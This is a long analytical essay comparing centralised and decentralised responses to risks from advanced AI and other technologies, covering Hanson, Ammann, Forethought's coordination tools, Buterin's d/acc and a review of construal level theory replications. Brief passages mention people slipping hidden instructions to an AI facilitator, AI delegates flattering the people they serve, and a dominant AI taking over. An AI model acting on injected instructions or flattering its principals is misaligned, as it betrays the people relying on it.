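The café model explains why one chain might run its branches more tightly. There could still be several chains, so the model falls well short of supporting a planned economy. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

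Goldstein and Salib add that even a perfectly informed planner could not produce a Pareto improvement on competitive markets that had no market failures. This follows from a standard theorem of welfare economics. The theorem does not settle the dispute over market failures, including the externalities that lead many people to want a single centre.

### Gambling on good rulers

The philosopher William MacAskill calls a society a "viatopia" if it is well placed to steer itself towards a truly wonderful future. Formally, its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a threshold is the right thing to aim at, and compare two strategies to show why. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. It has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success brings 50 per cent of the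 greatest possible value. In the other, society keeps its markets and elections and is certain to reach 45 per cent. If a failed seizure is worth nothing, the expected values are:

- Seizure of power: 0.2 × 50% = 10%
- Liberal strategy: 1 × 45% = 45%

Only the seizure has any chance of passing the threshold, but on average it does far worse. Goldstein and Salib are not certain which strategy follows from MacAskill's view. By their own standard of maximising expected value, the liberal strategy would be better even if it were certain to reach only 15 per cent.

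The example is a good argument against thresholds but a weaker one against seizing power, because the odds are invented. If the alternative were sure to achieve 45 per cent of what is possible, seizing power would be the better bet once its chance of success passed 90 per cent. If the alternative were sure to achieve only 15 per cent, a chance above 30 per cent would be enough. They allow that liberalism might achieve just 10 per cent, and at that level the two strategies in their example would tie. Somebody who used the same method but had more faith in a particular small group could reach the opposite conclusion. The earlier reasons to distrust such a group are stronger. It would need few supporters, so it could reward them instead of the public, and nobody could vote it out after a mistake.

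Goldstein and Salib also criticise the "long reflection", an idea from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. Under this plan, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then work out what is worth wanting before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars. Supporters have suggested lengths from a few centuries to a million years.

Economic growth makes it hard to keep society unchanged while people reflect. At 3 per cent a year, an economy becomes more than 350 times as large in two centuries, which transforms a society. Preventing such change would mean blocking even modest growth, and perhaps banning AI development and space settlement. If people can reflect while the world changes, it is unclear what the proposal adds, since liberal societies have been doing this for centuries. A superintelligent AI might finish the reflection in an hour, but somebody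 would still have to decide whether people must obey its conclusions or may reject them.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, had already attacked the proposal. He argued that many small local choices move in the same direction and within decades add up to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. He added that people might come to see a static world as ideal, and that a small group could keep the arrangement going forever if ending it required a strong consensus. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that eliminating the risk of nuclear war before the reflection starts might itself take a global government, yet whether to create one is exactly the sort of decision that the reflection would have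 to consider.

Several people defended the idea in an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. One thought a static world preferable to extinction or to competition that erodes human values, and added that societies changed very little for most of history. Another suggested allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse in principle. A third replied that, with unlimited resources, perhaps nothing short of total extinction is irreversible. Forbidding only irreversible changes avoids much of Hanson's criticism, because ordinary life could keep changing, but some body would still have to enforce the short list of prohibitions everywhere.

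### Mutual restraint without a ruler

Kant compared independent states to people living without law, each a standing threat to the others. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed a federation of free states that would renounce war among themselves, without giving any body the power to coerce them. He wanted the members to be republics, because citizens who have to pay for a war and fight in it will hesitate to start one. He conceded that reason pointed towards a world republic, but thought states would not accept it.

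Kant preferred separate states, even with the risk of war between them, to a universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a despotism that had crushed everything good in its subjects would finally collapse into anarchy. On this view, a world ruler would not bring lasting order. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that the world's people differ far more than those of any one country, so almost any major policy that applied to all of them would severely harm some.

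Kant's federation resembles the ten villages' agreement about the lake and has the same weakness, since it binds only those who join and still want to belong.

Deudney offers a stronger form of restraint in *Bounding Power*. He argues that both anarchy, where nobody restrains anybody, and hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler, threaten people's security. "Negarchy" is his term for an order that prevents both by having the parties bind one another. His main historical example is the United States between the constitution of 1787 and the Civil War. The constitution divided the federal government into branches that could obstruct each other, which one of the *Federalist Papers* defended by arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". The member states also kept their own militias and much of their authority.

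At the lake, each village might fit its waste pipe with a lock that needs two keys, each held by a different neighbour. No village could then dump waste without both neighbours' consent, and no one would have to fear an inspector. This would prevent the harm, whereas Kant's federation could only object afterwards. But a village that urgently needed to drain floodwater would be delayed while it found both keyholders and persuaded them.

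Deudney argues that people in different places have a greater need for such common restraints when technology makes it easier for them to destroy one another, and that nuclear weapons have extended this need to the whole world. He concludes that states need to bind each other through arms control, and that they can do so without a world state. His position is closer to Bostrom's than it looks, because Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough that a sufficiently effective negarchy might qualify.

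### Hanson's case for competition

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson explains that he favours less government because he thinks coordination problems are less severe, and existing ways of governing less competent, than supporters of government believe. He does not oppose government on moral principle.

*Will World Government Rot?* weighs the benefits and risks of world government. The benefits include common standards, wider trade and migration, action on carbon dioxide and an end to war between states. But very different peoples find it hard to agree, and rulers without outside rivals are freer to fight over spoils, suppress dissent and entrench themselves. The world would also have a single point of failure, which increases the risk of both global suicide and permanent totalitarianism.

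Hanson adds decay to these familiar drawbacks. Large software systems become so tangled that every change gets more expensive, until their owners discard them and start again. Legal codes grow more complex, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. By contrast, industries with many diverse firms keep innovating, and so do whole biospheres. Hanson leaves open which of these a world government would resemble, and the analogies cannot settle it, because an empire and a piece of software differ from a biosphere in many ways besides the number of centres. But a biosphere keeps innovating because species inside it compete and replace one another, so a world government that let its provinces try different laws might avoid decay for as long as it tolerated the differences.

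In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a world government that works well. The worry came from his own invention, "futarchy", under which people vote on goals and betting markets forecast which policies would achieve them. Present forms of government seem to him unable to manage a whole world, and a world government that used them would probably not last long. Futarchy might be competent enough, and the outcome would then depend on its goals. A futarchy with a long-term goal that ruled out the collapse of civilisation might be what humanity needs to reach the stars. One that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents could stop any rival from rising while the population dwindled comfortably towards extinction.

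That decline would come from what Hanson calls cultural drift. Societies with harmful customs used to lose out to their neighbours, but where competition is weak such customs can spread unopposed. Hanson suggests that governments were once too weak to suppress competition, and that this helped cultures to adapt. More capable governments would make some societies much better adapted and others much worse. He expects this wider range to be useful in the long run, after a transition that might be painful. The argument depends on there being many societies, so that successful ones can replace those that fail. A world government could also turn out well or badly adapted, but if it failed there would be no other society to replace it.

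Hanson uses "adaptive" as biologists do, so the winners are the societies that survive and spread. In Scott Alexander's story, the rats that gave up art were better adapted than those that kept it. Hanson and the writers who fear competition therefore describe much the same process, but disagree about whether its results are likely to be worth having. In the online discussion of the long reflection, one participant said that the society of emulated minds in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* would contain very little of what people value, and the reply was that it would contain a great deal.

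Suppose one country adopts a policy that makes it powerful and its people miserable. Goldstein and Salib would expect voters to remove the government. Deudney's theory leads us to ask whether other powers can stop the country from dominating them, and whether its own institutions can restrain its rulers. Hanson would look at whether the country outgrows its neighbours, because if it does, competition will spread the misery.

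### Harms that cross every border

Goldstein and Salib follow Coase in treating externalities as failed bargains, and they expect AI to make bargaining easier. They add that most externalities are local, such as the danger a driver poses to people nearby, and that those that reach everyone are more likely to be good, like scientific discoveries. AI might also make harms easier to measure, and therefore easier to tax.

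This account fits carbon dioxide badly, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere wherever people emit it. No body above the states has the power to collect a carbon tax. In the federation that Goldstein and Salib imagine, the widest layers impose the weakest requirements, yet only those layers could deal with a harm to everyone. Making bargaining easier doesn't help much either if a country does best by staying out, as three of the ten villages did.

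Goldstein and Salib draw an unexpected lesson from Bostrom's vulnerable world. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a way for the rich to make a believable promise. When revolution threatens, the rich offer to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to take it back once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise hard to break. Goldstein and Salib reason that if new technology gave ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, rulers would have more to fear and such promises would be more valuable. That may be right about an angry majority, but it does not help against Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", since no share of the wealth would buy them off.

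Mutual restraint is better suited to nuclear arsenals, which belong to a few governments that can inspect and threaten one another, than to weapons that small groups could make. To control those, each country would have to police its own people and convince the others that it was doing so. Competition offers the least protection against such weapons, because it works by replacing failures with successes, and no one would be left to replace a failure that killed everyone.

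### Those with no vote and no money

Markets respond to people who can pay and elections to people who can vote, and future people can do neither. Goldstein and Salib hope that longer lives will help, because people who expect to live for thousands of years have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. But they acknowledge that selfish, long-lived people would prefer investments whose returns they could keep, while the unborn would gain only from public goods such as new technology.

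Andreas Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues from principle that concern for freedom should extend to people in the far future. This can justify some limits on freedom now, for example to slow climate change. He expects few severe conflicts between present and future freedom, because what protects freedom in the near term largely protects it in the long term too. His argument gives present voters a reason to restrain themselves but leaves the decision to them.

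Animals get even less from these institutions. The theorem about efficient markets measures welfare by what market participants prefer, so a hen's suffering counts only if customers care about it. In the example of the leader with 100 units to spend, hens are not among the 1,000 residents, and cheap eggs may please the coalition. Having many centres allows one country to ban a cruel practice and show others that a country can manage without it. But it cannot stop the others, and its shops may keep importing eggs produced that way. A world government could ban or protect the practice everywhere, and its rulers would have no more reason to care about hens than other rulers do.

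Mutual restraint also leaves out people who have no power to restrain anyone. In Deudney's main example, the states and the federal government limited one another's power while millions of enslaved people had no part in that balance.

Goldstein and Salib are open to giving votes to AIs that have their own goals, but AIs are cheap to produce, so whoever could buy the most computing power might create the most voters. They suggest capping the AIs' total share of the vote or limiting how fast AIs may reproduce. They think an ordinary majority should not be able to change many of these rules.

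### Who sets the bounds

Alex Chalmers supports many centres, but in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* he argues that dispersing power is not enough. He is replying to activist groups that want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects, which would own and run small models for particular tasks. He traces their programme to anarchist thinkers such as Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, and to Murray Bookchin, who wanted self-governing municipalities to federate but keep ultimate sovereignty.

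Chalmers asks who would count as the community, and observes that the people who turn up are usually activists, academics and professionals. Somebody also has to pay for the scheme's computers, set standards so that different systems can work together, settle disputes about data, and protect small projects from wealthy companies that could outcompete or absorb them. He argues that communities cannot do all this by voluntary agreement because they lack the resources, the technical capacity and the legal authority.

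His alternative draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who admired the many overlapping associations in the United States. Each had limited authority, so a person could appeal from one to another. Tocqueville also saw that a decentralised community can still be unfree, because its members press one another to conform. In medicine, under Chalmers's approach, a licensing body could refuse to certify practices that used unsafe AI tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a procurement officer could decline to buy the tools. A higher level would set baseline rules. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found the same layered structure in some long-lasting systems for sharing water. Chalmers would leave a few larger problems, such as the security of the most advanced models, to states or groups of states.

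A reader of the essay replied that experts may have jobs to protect. Taxi drivers, for example, know a lot about driving but also have a strong reason to call a technology unsafe if it would replace them. Overlapping authority reduces this danger if people can turn to a different authority, but makes it worse if each authority has a veto.

Goldstein and Salib can accept most of what Chalmers says, because their liberalism already includes a government that supplies courts and public goods. The problem is harder between countries. If a body can enforce the bounds on a state that rejects them, it has final authority over those matters and is to that extent a single centre. Otherwise, the bounds hold only for the states that accept them. Kant accepted that weakness to avoid a universal ruler. Deudney would bind the enforcers too, so that the power to stop a dangerous act gives them little power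 to do anything else. For example, two villages that hold the keys to a neighbour's waste pipe can stop the neighbour from dumping but cannot tax it.

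## The case for better tools of voluntary agreement

The tannery village's bargain with its nine neighbours is worth 2 in total, so it fails if arranging each of the nine payments costs 0.5. If a new tool cut the cost to 0.05 per payment, the villages would gain 1.55 overall, and nobody would be forced to accept the deal.

Several writers on AI think that tools of this kind could change how whole societies coordinate. They hope to move the safety-autonomy frontier outward.

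### A route between domination and erosion

Nora Ammann fears both domination by one actor and the erosion of values by competition, and the obvious remedy for each makes the other more likely. A world authority could restrain competition but might itself come to dominate, while dispersing power makes domination harder but leaves more competitors. Values could also erode without anyone intending it, if people hand control to AI systems one step at a time, each step sensible for whoever takes it, and no group is strong enough to stop the process.

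In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann observes that both failures rest on the assumption that somebody has to lose. One party wins at everyone else's expense under domination, while nobody wins under erosion. To avoid both, she proposes a coalition of people and AI systems whose members keep finding Pareto improvements that are now too difficult to arrange.

The coalition would spend some of its gains on protection, such as more secure software and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and some on members-only benefits to give outsiders a reason to join. As the coalition grew, attacking it would take more resources, and staying out would mean forgoing more benefits.

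Ammann also disputes the assumption that good values are a handicap in competition. Honesty and respect for others make people easier to cooperate with, so if coalitions tend to beat loners, competition will favour those values. This is a fair reply to Scott Alexander's story of the rats on honesty, but it helps less with art, which the rats also lost. Art would survive only if a coalition had resources left after defending itself for things that bring no advantage. Ammann accepts this condition, and thinks a coalition that had to devote everything to defence would already have lost to erosion.

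Her plan assumes that AI improves gradually and that, for at least a few years, no single company, state or machine dominates the rest. She concedes that the plan might not help much if one system suddenly leapt far ahead.

### Four costs and the tools meant to lower them

Ammann sorts transaction costs into four groups and proposes a kind of infrastructure for each. The research group Forethought describes many of the same tools in more detail in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*.

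Information costs come first, because nobody can judge an offer without knowing what it would do. The villages need to know how far the tannery's waste spreads and what it does to the fish. Ammann suggests sensor networks, shared databases, and prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and the prices serve as forecasts. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), an overview of the series that includes the coordination sketches, adds tools that trace a claim to its source and show how reliable that source has been.

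People also have to find one another. When a reader noted that Ammann had omitted this, she agreed and classed it as an information cost. Forethought proposes "background networking", in which software keeps a private profile of what each person wants and can offer, searches for matches, and reveals just enough for both sides to decide whether to talk. A village with an idle cart might learn this way that the tannery would pay to have its waste carried off.

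Before a group can bargain, its members have to decide what they would accept. A village assembly, for example, may need weeks to settle what it would take in exchange for dirtier water. Forethought proposes an AI facilitator that privately interviews 3 to 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and drafts a proposal. If people object to the draft, the facilitator revises it. Forethought considers this the most achievable of its six main tools. However, participants might try to get their way by lying or by giving the AI hidden instructions.

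In *Coasean bargaining at scale*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind focuses on bargaining costs and imagines AI delegates that negotiate on people's behalf. A resident cannot haggle with every driver who uses the street at night, but a delegate could, while conducting thousands of other negotiations.

In Forethought's version, the delegates talk through a neutral mediator that can hear each side's secrets without passing them on. The tannery village could afford to pay its neighbours up to 11 in total, and they would need at least 9. A mediator that knew both figures could propose 10 without revealing either. Each side would still have a reason to misstate its figure, and as Forethought acknowledges, impossibility results in economics show that no mediator can always prevent this without giving up many good deals. Nobody yet knows, either, how to make an AI delegate reliably serve a person's deeper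 interests when flattering the person would be easier.

One reader of Ammann's essay thought Krier was too attached to personal delegates, and disliked an apparent suggestion that people must wait for human-level AI before improving how groups reason and coordinate. The reader argued that many useful pieces already exist and that most need no delegate. Ammann replied that she saw no need to wait either, and doubted that Krier saw one.

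The last group, the costs of monitoring and enforcement, matters most for dangerous technologies, because a state will not give up a weapon in return for a promise it cannot check. Inspection often fails because it exposes too much. Suppose the tannery refuses inspection because visitors might steal its recipe. Under Forethought's scheme for confidential monitoring, the tannery and its neighbours would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would examine all the tannery's records, report its conclusions and any signs of tampering to both sides, and then delete the data.

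Ammann also proposes sensors that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and computer hardware that can prove which program it ran. If a dispute still arose, Forethought proposes that an AI arbitrator handle it. The arbitrator could automatically release a deposit or impose a penalty, and the parties could appeal to humans for a higher fee.

A related tool would let an oversight body's AI compare an institution's public statements with its internal records, without any human seeing most of the data. Forethought mentions the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. This is only loosely a tool of voluntary agreement, since an institution with something to hide would probably submit to the check only if the law required it.

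Forethought lists its six tools roughly from most to least achievable, with confidential monitoring last. Cheap facilitation will probably arrive well before anyone can verify an arms treaty without seeing military secrets, so the prospects for voluntary agreement may improve least on the most dangerous problems.

### Paretotopia

Easier bargaining does not help if the strongest party would rather take everything. The engineer Eric Drexler's answer is "Paretotopia", a future in which the possible gains are so large that everyone loses less by sharing them than by fighting over them.

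Suppose two powers each hold 50 units of wealth, and the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. If total wealth stays at 100, war gives the stronger power an expected 60, which is more than the 50 it has now. If cooperation would raise the total to 1,000, half of that is 500, far more than the 60 it could expect from a war over the original 100.

If the winner of the war could then produce the 1,000 alone, fighting would be worth an expected 600 and would again look better than sharing. The argument therefore needs a further premise. It could be that the growth requires both powers, or that war would destroy much of what produces it. It could also be that extra wealth matters less to someone who already has a lot. A ruler who can do nearly everything he wants with 500 has little reason to accept a 40 per cent chance of losing it all to gain another 500.

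This second premise holds for people who want comfort, health and security, since those wants can be largely satisfied, but it fails for anyone who wants rank or wants every country to follow one religion, because no amount of wealth could satisfy everyone with such goals. It may also fail for an AI that wants as much as possible of something.

Ammann extends the argument to space. The accessible universe holds so much matter and energy that a powerful AI might do better to settle empty regions than to fight over the Earth. A reader objected that algae spread into contested water even when there is open water elsewhere. The objection is strong against anything that copies itself quickly enough to do both at once, because it could fight over the Earth without giving up the empty regions.

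### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack. He calls this approach "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" is short for "acceleration".

Buterin was reacting to what he saw as too many plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping the group would use it wisely. In online polls, he asked whether people would rather have a very dangerous technology controlled by a monopolist or delayed by ten years. He proposed three different monopolists, and large majorities chose delay each time. His respondents don't represent the general public, but the results show how much distrust a central authority would have to overcome even among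 people who like technology.

Buterin's historical argument starts with Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. He thinks this is a large part of why it could leave so much power to its cantons and to referendums. The uplands of Southeast Asia sheltered societies that lived without a state. He finds bad government on the open steppe of Central Asia, where attack was easy. If terrain affects politics this way, he reasons, technology might have the same effect as mountains.

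A few favourable cases cannot establish a rule, and defence can also protect the wrong people. A castle helps a lord resist both the king and his own peasants. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin wants the kind of defence that protected democratic Switzerland, not the kind that protected medieval lords in their castles. His second test is therefore that a technology should spread power and not leave an elite to decide what is right for everyone. In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), he extends the concern from governments to large companies and mobs, and looks for ways to spread technology and control over it so that none of the three outgrows the others.

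He divides defence into four categories, two for the physical world and two for information:

| Category | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of essentials |
| Small-scale physical | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, early detection, fast open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks that everyone recognises as attacks, such as theft by hackers | Secure chips, cryptographic proofs |
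| Information | Disputed cases, such as alleged misinformation | Community Notes |

Each example is meant to do something that a central authority would otherwise do. If clean indoor air slowed an epidemic and people could give themselves a vaccine within a month, governments would have less reason to order anyone to stay at home. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum rate the correction as helpful, so no official has to decide what is true. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing others, could let people show that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are.

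Bostrom's "freedom tags" would monitor everyone to stop the few lone attackers in his vulnerable world, whereas Buterin would try to make a released virus do much less harm without monitoring people. A surveillance system can be turned on innocent people, which is hard to do with an air filter. But filters and vaccines have to work against whatever the attacker invents, and Buterin offers no equivalent defence against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.

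Buterin acknowledges that decentralised groups find it much harder to deal with harms than to reward benefits, a weakness that bears directly on the lake. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which small donations determine how a larger fund is shared among projects that benefit the public. Donors could support projects they thought were good but could not oppose those they thought were harmful, so a perfectly neutral version would fund both sides of a war. Buterin proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's share, but many participants hated the idea. He concluded that this difficulty with harms is why even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

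He argues that people should sometimes put up with what offends them to keep their society free. Where they cannot, defensive technology may save them from having to decide whom to punish. The villages could fit filters to their wells and stop arguing about who had poisoned the water. But the fish would still die, because filters protect the people who use them but don't clean the shared lake.

### Cartels, coups and exclusion

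Anything that helps a group agree and trust its members will also help a group with bad aims. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible results of its proposals, and warns that AI companies might use such tools to collude against the rest of society. It therefore calls for "defence-favoured" coordination tools, which developers would choose and design with these abuses in mind.

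Secrecy causes much of the difficulty. A plot with ten members, each with a 5 per cent chance of betraying it, has about a 60 per cent chance of staying secret. If the plotters could use confidential monitoring to check on one another, and this cut each member's chance of betrayal to 1 per cent, the plot's chance of staying secret would rise to about 90 per cent. Plotters' distrust of each other protects everybody else, so a tool that creates trust removes some of that protection.

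Background networking works by learning what people privately want, and a government with access to these profiles could use them to find its critics. But if nobody can see the profiles, criminals can use the network to find partners. Forethought suggests filtering who sees what, though it says it is unsure how best to handle this conflict.

Another of its proposals, "charter tech", would analyse a constitution or company charter and predict how people might abuse its rules. The people who wrote the rules could then fix them, but somebody planning to seize power could use the same analysis to find loopholes. Forethought thinks the tool would be safest if everyone had it, because defenders would then know of a loophole as soon as attackers did. The defenders would still have to close the loophole before anybody used it, and constitutions are slow to amend.

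Tools that replace social ties may also weaken the good behaviour those ties encourage. People often deal fairly because their neighbours will remember how they acted, and Forethought worries that automated enforcement would give them less reason to be decent when no contract requires it.

Forethought gives three replies. Large groups could use the tools to organise against cartels and plotters. Some applications, such as open facilitation, offer little scope for misuse. Someone will almost certainly build these tools anyway, so careful developers should start early and influence how they turn out.

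The first reply has some force because small cliques already coordinate easily, whereas millions of customers or citizens do not. Making coordination easier could therefore help large groups most, provided they get the tools in time. But Forethought expects businesses to adopt the tools faster than governments and diplomats, which counts against this reply. The claim that the tools are coming anyway is a better reason to shape them than to speed them up. Forethought itself considers it an open question whether the tools would do more good than harm, and has not yet settled which are best to build.

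Whoever controls the tools could also gain a new kind of central power. If most delegates and mediators ran on one company's AI model, a hidden bias in that model would tilt millions of bargains in the same direction, even though every party had signed freely.

### Unequal starting points

A Pareto improvement is measured from the starting position, however unfair, so making bargaining easier does not settle which starting rights are fair. Suppose custom gives the tannery village a right to dump. Dumping is worth 11 to it after its own share of the damage, and does 9 worth of damage to the other nine villages. They cannot offer it enough to stop, so it carries on and pays them nothing. If the nine villages began with a right to clean water instead, the tannery would carry on but would have to pay them at least 9.

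Ammann recognises that the rich usually get richer from trade. In her example, Alice has 2 units, Bob has 1, and both amounts double every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, who is one year behind her. Ammann suggests that this inequality may be acceptable if everyone is getting richer that fast.

This comfort depends on equal growth rates. If Alice's wealth doubles every year and Bob's grows by half, she has 2,048 units after ten years. Bob reaches that figure almost nine years later, and the delay keeps growing. Buterin similarly told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between competing AIs, but a small lead widens if the growth rate rises. In the worst case, a sudden breakthrough lets its discoverer take over everything. Even a constant ratio matters for things in fixed supply, such as land or political influence,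 because Alice can always outbid Bob for them.

Unequal tools would add to inequalities of wealth, because a rich person's delegate could run for longer on better computers and might win better terms. Forethought fears that expensive systems will help wealthy parties first, while progress on society-wide problems lags. It recommends directing effort towards very large groups and international diplomacy, where commercial demand will be weaker.

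People with nothing to sell are in the worst position, because a coalition held together by mutual gain has no obvious place for them. One reader said that Ammann had overlooked the "intelligence curse" in her essay. This is the worry that once AI does most of the work, powerful people and institutions will have little reason to look after everybody else. Ammann cites several reasons, collected by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, for thinking that powerful AIs might still keep humans around. Supporting humans would take very little of an advanced civilisation's resources, an AI that is kind to the weak could show other AIs that it is a good partner, and existing property rights might be a convenient set of rules for AIs to share. These reasons give people some hope of being treated well, but people would still have no way to insist on it.

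### Those who refuse to join

The agreement at the lake was weakest against villages that never signed, and easier negotiation does not remove the advantage of staying out. Ammann expects a large coalition to change outsiders' incentives by offering them more and making attacks on it less worthwhile. She also relies partly on alignment, since she finds it hard to imagine a stable coalition with AI systems that have no concern for others. The plan fails if one actor has a decisive advantage over everyone else combined, because that actor would need nothing the coalition could offer and would have nothing to fear from it.

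Short of that, success depends on the offence-defence balance. Suppose the coalition holds 90 of the world's 100 units of resources and a hostile outsider holds the other 10. If blocking each unit of attack takes 3 units of defence, full protection takes 30 and leaves 60 for everything else. If it takes 9, full protection uses all 90. If it takes more than 9, the coalition cannot fully protect itself. Size can make up for a moderate disadvantage in defence, but not for an extreme one, such as an easily made weapon that kills millions.

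Ammann's best guess is that the world favours defence, though she says this is an empirical question that nobody can answer with much confidence. She recommends acting as if it does, because if it favours offence, there may be little anyone can do. Supporters of a single centre would reply that preventive policing and global government might save a world that favours offence, so acting as if the world favours defence could mean neglecting the remedy that would work.

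A reader asked what Ammann would do if she became convinced that offence had the advantage. Another reader, paraphrasing Drexler, replied that rivals often cannot tell a defensive build-up from preparations for an attack, so each responds to the other's defences with more weapons. If countries could prove that their systems could only be used for defence, they could build far more of them without alarming anyone, and so stay safe even when defence cost more than attack. Where attack was so cheap that no amount of defence would be enough, the same reader thought people might have to agree not to develop the technology, or centralise the authority needed to stop it.

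## Whether thinking about the distant future biases people towards central control

Robin Hanson suspects that people's willingness to put one body in charge of a danger depends partly on how far in the future the danger is. He thinks people who picture the distant future tend to imagine wise design replacing competition, while people facing a problem next month pay more attention to practical obstacles.

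To test this suspicion, researchers would have to change how far away a problem is and keep everything else the same. They could describe one danger to two groups of people, with the same probability, number of deaths and possible responses, but tell one group that it will arise in five years and the other that it will arise in 500. If the second group is more likely to want a single body in charge, distance itself has changed people's answers. At the lake, the villages could vote on hiring an inspector to stop pollution that starts next spring, or on a plan to hire one when the same pollution starts in 200 years. The payoffs are identical, so a village that votes differently in the two cases must have some other reason.

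Even if writers on the distant future tended to favour central control, that would not be enough to show that thinking about the distant future had biased them. They mostly study extinction, permanent tyranny and risks that build up over centuries, and someone could favour central control for those problems regardless of how far off they are. People who choose to write about the distant future may also have been more inclined towards central control before they started.

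The fondness for central control in this literature is easy to exaggerate. Bostrom stops short of recommending a world state, and even Goldstein and Salib, who criticise the literature, say its writers rarely call for openly illiberal policies.

### Construal level theory

Hanson's suspicion draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the 1990s. According to the theory, people construe, or mentally represent, distant things more abstractly, keeping the main point and dropping the details. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

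The theory covers distance in time, distance in space, social distance (how different another person is from oneself) and unlikelihood. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* why abstraction might help people think about all four. For example, a request to "play a CD" makes sense only where people have CDs, but the more abstract request to play some music makes sense almost anywhere.

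In an experiment published in 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Those who imagined next year chose abstract descriptions more often, by 0.92 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 82 per cent of the "next year" group would score above the "tomorrow" group's average, compared with 50 per cent with no effect.

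Kentaro Fujita and colleagues used the same questionnaire in 2006 to study physical distance. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine having moved into a new flat, either less than 3 miles away or more than 3,000 miles away near Los Angeles. The students then chose a description for each of 13 activities. Those who imagined the distant flat chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.55 standard deviations.

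Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of distance and abstraction and found an average effect of 0.475. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. A standard correction, which adds estimates for the apparently missing studies, reduced the average to 0.299. Such corrections can reduce the average too much when studies differ as much as these did.

Calderon and colleagues then organised a much larger test, the Construal Level International Multilab Replication project, in which 78 laboratories recruited 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They repeated the experiments on time and space and adapted the same questionnaire to test social distance and unlikelihood. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. The effects of space and unlikelihood were too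 small to distinguish from zero. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, apparently because the abstract descriptions sound nicer and people described those who resembled them more nicely. This effect disappeared when the researchers allowed for how nice the descriptions sound.

| Test of distance and abstraction | People | Effect, in standard deviations | Share of the "far" group above the "near" average |
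|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and Trope, time | 32 | 0.92 | 82% |
| Soderberg and colleagues, all four distances | 125 studies | 0.475 | 68% |
| The same, corrected for missing studies | 125 studies | 0.299 | 62% |
| Calderon and colleagues, time | 2,941 | 0.08 | 53% |

Half of the earlier studies had 70 participants or fewer, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 takes nearly 5,000. In a small study, an effect that size can reach statistical significance only if chance greatly exaggerates it. If journals publish mainly significant results, the average published effect will be far too large.

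A separate project supports the same conclusion. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate when repeated with two and a half times the original number of participants.

Defenders of the theory have replied. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the multilab project, objects that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language used, and that some manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. It reports a reanalysis and a new replication that both found an effect of time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, also questions the design, but argues for asking how psychologists should revise the theory rather than whether it passed or failed.

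The complaint about inattention is only partly convincing. About 17 per cent of participants in the multilab project could not correctly say what they had been asked to imagine, but excluding them left the estimated effect of time at 0.08. The questionnaire can also detect abstract thinking, since scores change a lot when researchers directly tell people to think abstractly.

But a more vivid exercise might produce a larger effect. In a study by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, students entered the date one day or one year ahead and spent a minute imagining their lives at that time. The researchers had announced their analysis in advance and excluded people who got the date wrong. Among the remaining 485, the effect was 0.276. Ledgerwood also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, and she and her colleagues now think its average was probably too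 high. They also list an unpublished study of 897 people that found a small effect in the opposite direction.

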